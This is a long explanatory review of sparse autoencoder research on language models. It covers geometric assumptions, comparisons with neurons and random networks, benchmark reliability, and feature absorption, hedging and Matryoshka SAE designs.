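In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each SAE design can find only concepts with a suitable shape in activation space. Each latent is active in some region of that space, and the encoder's design limits the region's shape. A latent can detect a concept cleanly only if a region of that shape contains the concept's examples and excludes other examples.

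| Design | Where a latent is active | Concepts that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from everything else |
| TopK | Within a range of angles | Those that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE, their own design | Near a learned point | Those that lie far enough apart |

They first tested this with clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner cluster surrounded by others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had perfect detectors for an outer cluster, but their F1 scores for an inner one never exceeded 0.5. SpaDE detected both perfectly.

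In a second test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only if they could use more latents than the cluster had dimensions. The other SAE designs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues built these data to have the two properties that they designed SpaDE to handle, so its success shows that a matching assumption helps, but not that language models have this geometry. They also studied only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a single word in a text can be a noun, name a country and start a sentence all at once. They found the same pattern in DINOv2, an image model, where SpaDE had the best detectors for ten classes of object, and a few of those detectors were perfect. But people chose those classes, and the network may not use each one as a single feature.

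### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts do not fit any single direction. In several language models, the days of the week lie around a circle, so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and surfaces for ages, temperatures, colours and years in Llama 3.1 8B. The model also uses these shapes, since its answer probabilities changed smoothly when the researchers moved its activations from the average for one day towards the average for the next.

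When data lie on a circle, the ambiguity that sparsity was supposed to remove returns. Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to cover the circle. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, and rotating all three by the same angle works too. An SAE may instead use a dozen latents, each covering a short stretch of the circle, with arbitrary boundaries between stretches. Two SAEs can therefore describe the same circle correctly with no latents in common.

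Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. SAEs gave each shape a small, fixed group of latents only when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer active, they split the shapes among unrelated latents, and with more, they spread each shape over many redundant ones. In Llama, all five SAE designs they tried spread shapes over redundant latents. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents that responded to the final digit and others that responded to the decade.

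None of these latents is a natural feature if the natural feature is the whole curve, but the SAE still captures the curve. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude each other, and the groups recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. One group revealed a shape they had not been looking for, representing how uncertain a scientific measurement was. But they consider the grouping unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

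### How closely real activations meet the conditions

Even for features that are single directions, the proofs cover very few active features at once. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Under the classical guarantee, which Bhalla and colleagues build on, a description with k active directions is the sparsest possible if every overlap is below 1/(2k − 1). In *SynthSAEBench*, the average feature has an overlap of 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. At that level the guarantee covers three active features, and the benchmark has 34.

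Language models are probably further from meeting the guarantee's conditions. If about 200 features are active in Gemma at once, as the best L0 suggests, every overlap between features would have to be below 0.0025. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce an overlap of 0.15 in a model of Gemma's size. Adding dimensions reduces the overlap only slowly. With ten trillion features, it falls below 0.1 at about 6,000 dimensions, and at 0.1 the guarantee still covers only five active features.

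These are worst-case limits, and SAEs can do well beyond them, as the 0.88 on the benchmark shows. A theorem by Wu and Yu, cited in *Sparse but Wrong*, allows the number of active features to grow in proportion to one over the square of the overlap. At an overlap of 0.15, that is about 44 times a constant. But the theorem guarantees only that the true dictionary is better than similar ones, and a very different dictionary might be better.

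Hillar and Sommer's proof also requires samples of every possible combination of k features, but not every combination occurs in language. If "golden retriever" never appears without "dog", one latent for both gives a sparser description than two, which causes the failure called feature absorption. SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly. Bhalla and colleagues count an SAE as usable if it explains at least 85 per cent of the variance.

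According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the strengths of a learned dictionary's directions are nearly unique if the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse combination of those directions. This helps with decomposing activations with a given dictionary, but it does not show that the dictionary is the right one. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree if they share an objective, the samples are representative, training finds the best solution, and that solution is unique. Researchers can control the objective and the sampling, but uniqueness depends on the model's activations, and Ghosh and colleagues have to assume it.

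## Sparse autoencoders on language models, compared with neurons and random networks

Gao claims that SAE latents are closer to the true concepts than neurons are. The best-known early evidence comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2023 compared SAE latents with the neurons of the same small network. Other researchers later took similar measurements on random networks and with partly random dictionaries, and several of the scores hardly changed.

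### Latents and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for each of the network's 512 neurons, and left out the 460 that never or almost never fired.

Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. A polysemantic neuron often seems to have a single meaning when judged only by the texts that activate it most strongly. Jermyn therefore looked at examples from 11 equal bands between zero and each unit's maximum activation, and rated how well each band fitted one overall explanation. He rated 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented. The median band of a latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

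An automated test showed a smaller gap. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples of its activity, then used it to judge which next tokens the unit made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of sparsity. There are eight times as many latents as neurons, so each latent can cover a narrower range of text, and narrow units are easier to describe. The human ratings also came from one person on the team, and the neurons came from a very small model. Some researchers have since argued that neurons in larger models are much more readable than these.

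### One latent followed through its tests

The patterns that make a latent's activity readable could come entirely from the text. Passages in Arabic will probably produce similar activations whatever the network does with them, and an SAE can pick out those activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested a few latents, including one that responds to Arabic script, to see whether the network uses them.

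Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent fires. The share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active. The latent misses some Arabic, including several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another latent fired instead. Over 40 million tokens, the Arabic latent's activity correlated at 0.74 with a simple statistical score for Arabic script.

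An SAE is trained on activations alone, so the weights that turn those activations into predictions provide an independent check. Bricken and colleagues multiplied the latent's direction by these weights and found that the latent mainly makes Arabic characters more likely. When they removed the latent's contribution, the network became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the network the numbers 1 to 10 and held the latent at its maximum, the network continued in Arabic script.

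No single neuron matches this latent. Twenty-seven neurons contribute substantially to the latent's direction, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. Bricken and colleagues also looked at the 20 texts that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons and found Arabic only once.

Bricken and colleagues chose these latents partly because a computer can easily recognize a script, so the results may make the method look better than it is. A latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, had a correlation of only 0.38 with the statistical score for base64. They attributed the low correlation to the score being too broad. Larger dictionaries divide base64 among several latents. To test the dictionary as a whole, they replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which preserved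 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to better predictions.

### A production model

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

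Some latents responded to things far more abstract than a script. One kind fired both on code with security flaws and on discussions of such flaws. Many can't be detectors for particular words, because they responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated about 1,000 examples of the latent's activity, and the strongest all matched the bridge. The latent responded more weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present.

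They also found that changing the values of latents changed the model's behaviour in corresponding ways. In the best-known case, amplifying latents for the bridge made Claude mention it in every answer. Chris Potts of Stanford recounts this in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his notes to a song about the SAE debate. The result shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because the amplified values are well outside the usual range.

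### SAEs trained on random networks

If a readable latent reflects something the network has learned, it should disappear when that learning is removed. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their network and training another SAE on the shuffled network. Many of the new SAE's latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the team could not convincingly explain them.

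Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the test to much larger networks in a study that they revised in January 2026. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs with 32 active latents on several versions of each model:

- the trained model
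- the model as it was before training
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation

Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the right tokens were marked in further examples. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. On most reconstruction measures, the random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the noise version. On the smallest models, the random networks scored clearly lower than the trained ones, which agrees with the result of Bricken and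 colleagues, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves that sparsity. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z has only a few nonzero strengths. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces Wx = (WD)z, so the same few strengths describe the result, but along new directions. The nonlinear function in an MLP complicates this, but in a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions, the points still lay along three arms after passing through a random MLP.

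The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features to find, into an untrained MLP. SAEs could describe the MLP's outputs almost as sparsely as when its inputs were sparse data. The same kind of MLP also made word embeddings easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

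Whether a random network's latents are natural depends partly on where their structure comes from. If the network merely preserves the structure of text, the latents may correspond to real concepts in the text, even though no network has learned to use them. They are artefacts if the network creates the structure itself.

The main reply is that the scoring method hides a large difference between the latents of trained and untrained networks. According to the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the way the test generates and scores explanations. One example latent from an untrained network fired only on the word "papers", which makes it about as easy to explain as a latent can be. One from the trained model fired on phrases about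 economic development. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, add that such scores mix the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the latent.

Heap and colleagues found this difference themselves when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. Trained networks also had latents that fired on many tokens and still scored well, while in random networks, latents that fired on more tokens generally had worse explanations. Heap and colleagues say that their results do not show that SAEs learn nothing from training.

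Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite this result and respond that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once (a fork), need not be rare in the data. This would explain why random networks do better on text than on chess, and it favours the view that the sparse structure comes from the data.

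Even a latent for a single token can matter to a trained network. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted such latents at every depth of several models. This significantly lowered the model's score for the corresponding token in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer with one set of SAEs. But the consequences depended on who had trained the SAEs. With one public collection, LlamaScope, the token recovered to within a factor of two of its former rank at least 96 per cent of the time, while deleting latents from other collections did much more damage. A natural feature's importance to the model should not depend on how researchers trained the SAE.

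A high average readability score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned. Tests of a latent's effects are harder to pass by chance, because a random network's predictions are meaningless and no latent could turn them into sensible Arabic.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained network and instead make part of the SAE random. They compare fully trained SAEs with three variants. In the first, the decoder directions are random and frozen, but the SAE still learns when each latent should fire. In the second, the encoder is frozen and responds to random patterns, so the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder directions. In the third, the decoder is "soft-frozen", meaning its directions can change but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with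 its random starting direction.

One test used a sparse autoencoder with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The first task was to classify texts with a single latent, for example by the profession of the person described. The second was to edit facts by transferring latents from one word to another. For example, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. The editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

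| SAE | Variance explained | Classification with one latent | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated readability was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that handicapped SAEs match trained ones and that the standard measures cannot be used to establish that a decomposition is meaningful.

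The headline comparison uses whichever handicapped version scores best on each measure, and no single version does well on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range, but a latent can pick up much of a feature without pointing exactly along it. If r is the random starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed and has an overlap of 0.6 with f. A random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have an overlap of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows an overlap of 0.31, and reduced the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

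The readability result has a similar weakness. The test measures whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires, and an SAE with either kind of frozen decoder can still learn when each latent should fire. Freezing the encoder mostly prevents this, and only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 in that case.

The fact-editing score also needs careful interpretation, because an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. It fails completely at the first task and succeeds completely at the second. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, all the SAEs, trained or handicapped, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One handicapped SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, so the test barely distinguished good dictionaries from useless ones in these two settings. On the middle layer of Gemma, where the test did distinguish them, the trained SAE clearly beat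 the SAEs with fully random directions.

The classification test is noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated it on a public SAE for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the test's random seed. He calculated that two single runs would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and handicapped SAEs 30 times on each measure, across all the models and layers. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at classification in 21 and at fact editing in 20.

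Training does improve the dictionary, but by less than the scores alone would suggest. A classification score of 0.72 is weak evidence of a latent for the concept, because fixed random directions reach 0.69. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

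They also tested reconstruction on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. This is another case of good reconstruction with poor recovery, although the space was unusually crowded. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature overlaps its nearest neighbour by about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*.

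### Probing and steering

A dictionary that matches a network's concepts more closely should help people detect those concepts or change the network's behaviour. Researchers have compared dictionaries with methods that don't need them for both uses.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a property from a network's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose work Chanin reviews, found that probes using SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. This isn't very surprising, since an SAE discards some of the information in the activations, while a probe trained directly on them can use the labels to find any direction. On a benchmark of 113 datasets based on their study, the public SAE that Chanin examined averaged 76 per cent accuracy with one latent and 80 per cent with five. Many of these concepts therefore do not correspond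 neatly to one latent.

Defenders of SAEs have some grounds to object that the benchmarks are poor. Chanin audited six measures from the standard test suite for SAEs and found that two of them, at some settings, gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. But the most reliable of the six was based on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAEs did worse than plain probes.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, for instance by adding a fixed direction to them. An SAE provides many candidate directions without labelled examples, but *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave its work on them lower priority.

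*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), a reply, attributes much of the poor result to the labels *AxBench* used to choose its latents. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public site with automatically written descriptions of latents. With a different labelling method, SAEs performed about as well as the benchmark's LoRA baseline, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. This makes sense if what activates a latent is a poor guide to what the latent causes. In that case, the dictionary did contain useful directions, and SAEs did poorly earlier partly because the right latents weren't found. The paper also concedes that SAEs are not the cure-all they were once thought to be.

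Potts, who helped create *AxBench*, makes a more general objection in *Methodological disaster zone*. SAEs appeal to researchers because they need no supervision, but he argues that people reintroduce it when they adjust the training until they like the latents, or choose training data to suit a task. He estimates that the computing for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and thinks that training thousands or even millions of small supervised models could be cheaper than training one large SAE.

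These results leave Gao's claim partly intact. In the one-layer model, latents were far more readable than neurons, and some had specific effects on predictions that no single neuron had. Neither random control included neurons, so neither overturns the comparison between latents and neurons. However, the controls undermine the inference that readable latents represent real concepts, and the probing results give little reason to think that the network computes with latents as its units. The Arabic latent also supports Gao's argument against the strongest version of Wentworth's view.

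The most promising use left for SAEs is discovering concepts, since a probe can only detect a concept that someone has already thought of. Potts doubts that SAEs do this reliably either. A dictionary has a fixed size, and nobody has shown that it will contain a network's most important or most common concepts. If a concept has no latent, the network may lack the concept or the SAE may have missed it, and the only way to find out with SAEs is to train another one with different settings.

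## What happens to features when the dictionary grows

If an SAE has no latent for a concept, the simplest remedy is to train a larger SAE. Ideally, this would add the missing latents and keep the old ones, but in practice many of the old ones change too.

Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting in their one-layer model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, and a larger dictionary had three. One fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text.

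Splitting a feature into several latents can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked at a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and found one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. Both are easy to understand, and anyone who wants all the words that start with L can combine them.

### Absorption

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a LessWrong post, describes a more troublesome change called feature absorption. A latent for "starts with L" stops firing on a few words, such as "lion", and a more specific latent fires instead, representing both the animal and its first letter. The texts that activate the general latent most strongly all contain words that start with L, so a reader has no reason to suspect the exceptions.

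Absorption lowers the SAE's loss. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with L" and f₂ the direction for "lion", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "lion" both are present, so the activations are f₁ + f₂. By Pythagoras' theorem their length is √2, or about 1.41. A dictionary can have separate latents for f₁ and f₂, or it can have one for f₁ and one that points along f₁ + f₂. Both reconstruct every word exactly, but their L1 penalties differ (before multiplying by λ):

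| Word | Separate latents | Merged latent for "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | 1 | 1 |
| "lion" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

The merged version saves 0.59 units each time "lion" appears. It works only if the general latent stays off on "lion". The encoder can keep it off by measuring the activations along f₁ − f₂, which gives 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion".

Partial absorption helps too, as Chanin and colleagues prove for a slightly different SAE whose dictionary directions can have any length. With the length fixed at 1, suppose the "lion" latent's direction is proportional to f₂ + δf₁, where δ is between 0 and 1. The general latent then fires at 1 − δ, and the penalty on "lion" is

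(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The sparsity penalty is 2 without absorption, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at full absorption (δ = 1). Because it keeps falling as δ increases, training can reach full absorption through small steps that each reduce the loss.

Counting active latents instead of adding up their strengths does not remove the incentive for absorption. *Looking for feature absorption automatically*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of "Sam" and "short". The two words need three activations in total if "starts with S" and "short" have separate latents, but only two with absorption.

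Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Partial absorption still occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time. The general latent then fired on inputs that contained both, but at only about two-thirds of its usual strength.

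### How often absorption occurs

Chanin and colleagues studied first letters in language models because a word's first letter is easy to check. They trained probes to read the letter from Gemma's activations and looked for the corresponding SAE latents. In one SAE, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word.

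A latent for "short" fired instead of the general "starts with S" latent. Its direction overlapped with the probe's by only 0.12, about a fifth of the general latent's overlap, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating this latent made the model worse at naming the first letter. Ablating only the part of its direction that didn't point along the probe had no significant effect. The model was therefore using "starts with S" on this word, even though the latent for it was off.

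To estimate how common absorption is, they counted the cases in which the probe got the letter right, every latent for that letter was inactive, and ablation identified one other latent that partly shared the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report that absorption affected about half (0.49) of the cases the probe got right for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

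The true absorption rate for first letters is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because a word always determines its first letter and few other concepts imply another so strictly.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a large enough SAE might find a set of true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no different set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A set of natural features would presumably be at least unique and complete.

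They tested for completeness with a method called stitching, which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

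Eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small had dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so a latent counted as novel if its overlap with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Compared with the smallest dictionary, the second-smallest had 657 novel latents out of 1,536. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary had an overlap of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs.

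The mismatch comes mainly from the change in size. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, compared with 57 per cent after this doubling. The error was still falling at the largest size tried, 98,304 latents, where the last doubling lowered it from 1.21 to 1.14.

The count of novel latents is approximate. The merged "lion" latent has an overlap of 0.71 with each of its two parts, just above the threshold. A latent that merges three parts equally would have an overlap of 0.58 with each, so the rule would class it as novel even if the smaller dictionary had all three parts. Leask and colleagues did check the rule against the measured errors, and latents below the threshold usually improved the reconstruction.

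### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training an SAE on another SAE's dictionary. This meta-SAE treats each of the dictionary's 49,152 directions as a data point and rebuilds it from about 4 of 2,304 meta-latents. It explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

Many of the parts made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Absorption would produce the last of these. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

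The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Large dictionaries therefore seem to contain many combinations of what small dictionaries represent separately.

This is good evidence that the latents of a large SAE are not atomic, but weaker evidence that the meta-latents are atomic. The meta-SAE applies the sparsity assumption a second time, so the meta-latents may be artefacts for the same reasons as the original latents, and it leaves 45 per cent of the variance unexplained. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

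### Splits without a meaning

When a base64 latent splits, each part has a clear meaning, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found splits whose parts had none that they could identify. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, they studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model represents whether the right answer, here Mary, was the first or second name. This property has only two values, but SAEs trained on such sentences often spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with no apparent theme, and the groups hardly overlapped.

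Chance alone does not explain this, because SAEs trained with other seeds or on other sentences produced latents more similar than chance would predict. Makelov and colleagues showed with artificial data that the loss itself can favour such splits. They generated each data point by choosing one of two opposite points in 100 dimensions with equal probability, each at a distance of 2 from the centre, and adding random noise with a spread of 1 in every dimension. The data form two clusters, and an ideal SAE would have one latent for each.

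They compared the best possible SAE of this kind with one that had 1,000 latents pointing in random directions drawn from the same two clusters. The random SAE had the lower total loss at every penalty strength they tried, up to the point where the best possible SAE had almost stopped firing. They estimated the losses for an unlimited supply of data, so the result is not due to having too little data. SAEs they trained on the data also used many latents.

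An SAE can reduce its loss more by describing how individual points differ than by recognizing the two clusters. The average squared length of a data point is 104, of which 100 comes from the noise and 4 from the choice of cluster. Two latents along the line between the clusters can account for at most 5 of the 104, 4 from the choice of cluster and 1 from the noise along that line. A thousand latents in many directions can also capture some of the remaining 99.

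More latents also do not guarantee that an SAE will cover everything the model uses. One part of GPT-2 represents both the name that is the right answer and the repeated name, and changing either affects the output. Of the 216 names in the sentences, SAEs often learned a fairly accurate latent for almost every one as the right answer, but never for more than 22 as the repeated name, even with 8,192 latents. The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the directions for the right answers, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names.

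### Why small dictionaries are not the solution

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, but small dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. *Feature Hedging* shows that if two features tend to occur together and the SAE has room for only one of them, the latent for that feature will include some of the other.

In the simplest test, the SAE had a single latent for two features, and a fifth of the inputs with the general feature also contained the specific one. The latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. Mixing in the specific feature reduces the average reconstruction error, just as a latent halfway between two features does when L0 is too low. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent the mixing, because the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one.

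One experiment measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the part that now has its own latent. They did so at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, a single added latent responded to style sheet links in web pages, and the old latent that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

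No choice of size avoids both problems, because larger dictionaries have more absorption and smaller ones have more hedging.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The leading repair, the Matryoshka SAE, adds the assumption that concepts come in levels, from general to specific. If ĥ₁ to ĥₙ are its reconstructions from longer and longer initial parts of the dictionary, the main part of the loss is

‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖²

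If "starts with L" is in the first part and "lion" comes later, the first reconstruction of the word "lion" can't use the "lion" latent. The squared error is then 1 if the general latent fires, because only f₂ is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction error, which it doesn't do in an ordinary SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with a standard one on Gemma 2 2B. Both had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

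| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE was also better at isolating single concepts. As the dictionary grew, its scores on most tests held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell. The five reconstructions increased training time by about 50 per cent.

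In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and also a general one that still covered both names.

The benefit is less clear where researchers know the features in advance. On models trained to play chess and Othello, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage in recovering the state of the board and did slightly worse than the other SAEs at high L0. They attribute the decline partly to the chess model's small size.

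Hedging may partly explain why Matryoshka SAEs detected the known features of *SynthSAEBench* well but matched their directions poorly, because a latent whose direction leans towards related features can still fire at the right times. The first part of a Matryoshka dictionary acts as a very small SAE, so Chanin and colleagues argue that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. They tried to make the two effects cancel out by giving the smaller parts of the dictionary less weight in the loss, since hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some.

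On artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step from the full dictionary to the smallest part improved several scores, though higher weights did better on one test of concept removal, which the researchers could not explain. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance the effects for every feature. A researcher who assumes that concepts come in levels therefore has to choose how many levels to use, how large each should be and how much weight to give each.

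### Keeping the latents that matter to the model

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add a different assumption, which is that the latents worth keeping are those that matter most to the model's predictions. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE.
2. Score each latent in the smallest part of the dictionary by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the model's prediction loss changes along its direction.
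3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 per cent of the total score.
4. Copy the encoder directions of these latents into a new SAE, freeze them, and start everything else afresh.

After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. New SAEs built around this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on some other tests, but their automated readability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 settings. Finding the core also required seven training runs. In the main version, the core did not count towards the limit on active latents, but a version with an equal limit gave similar results.

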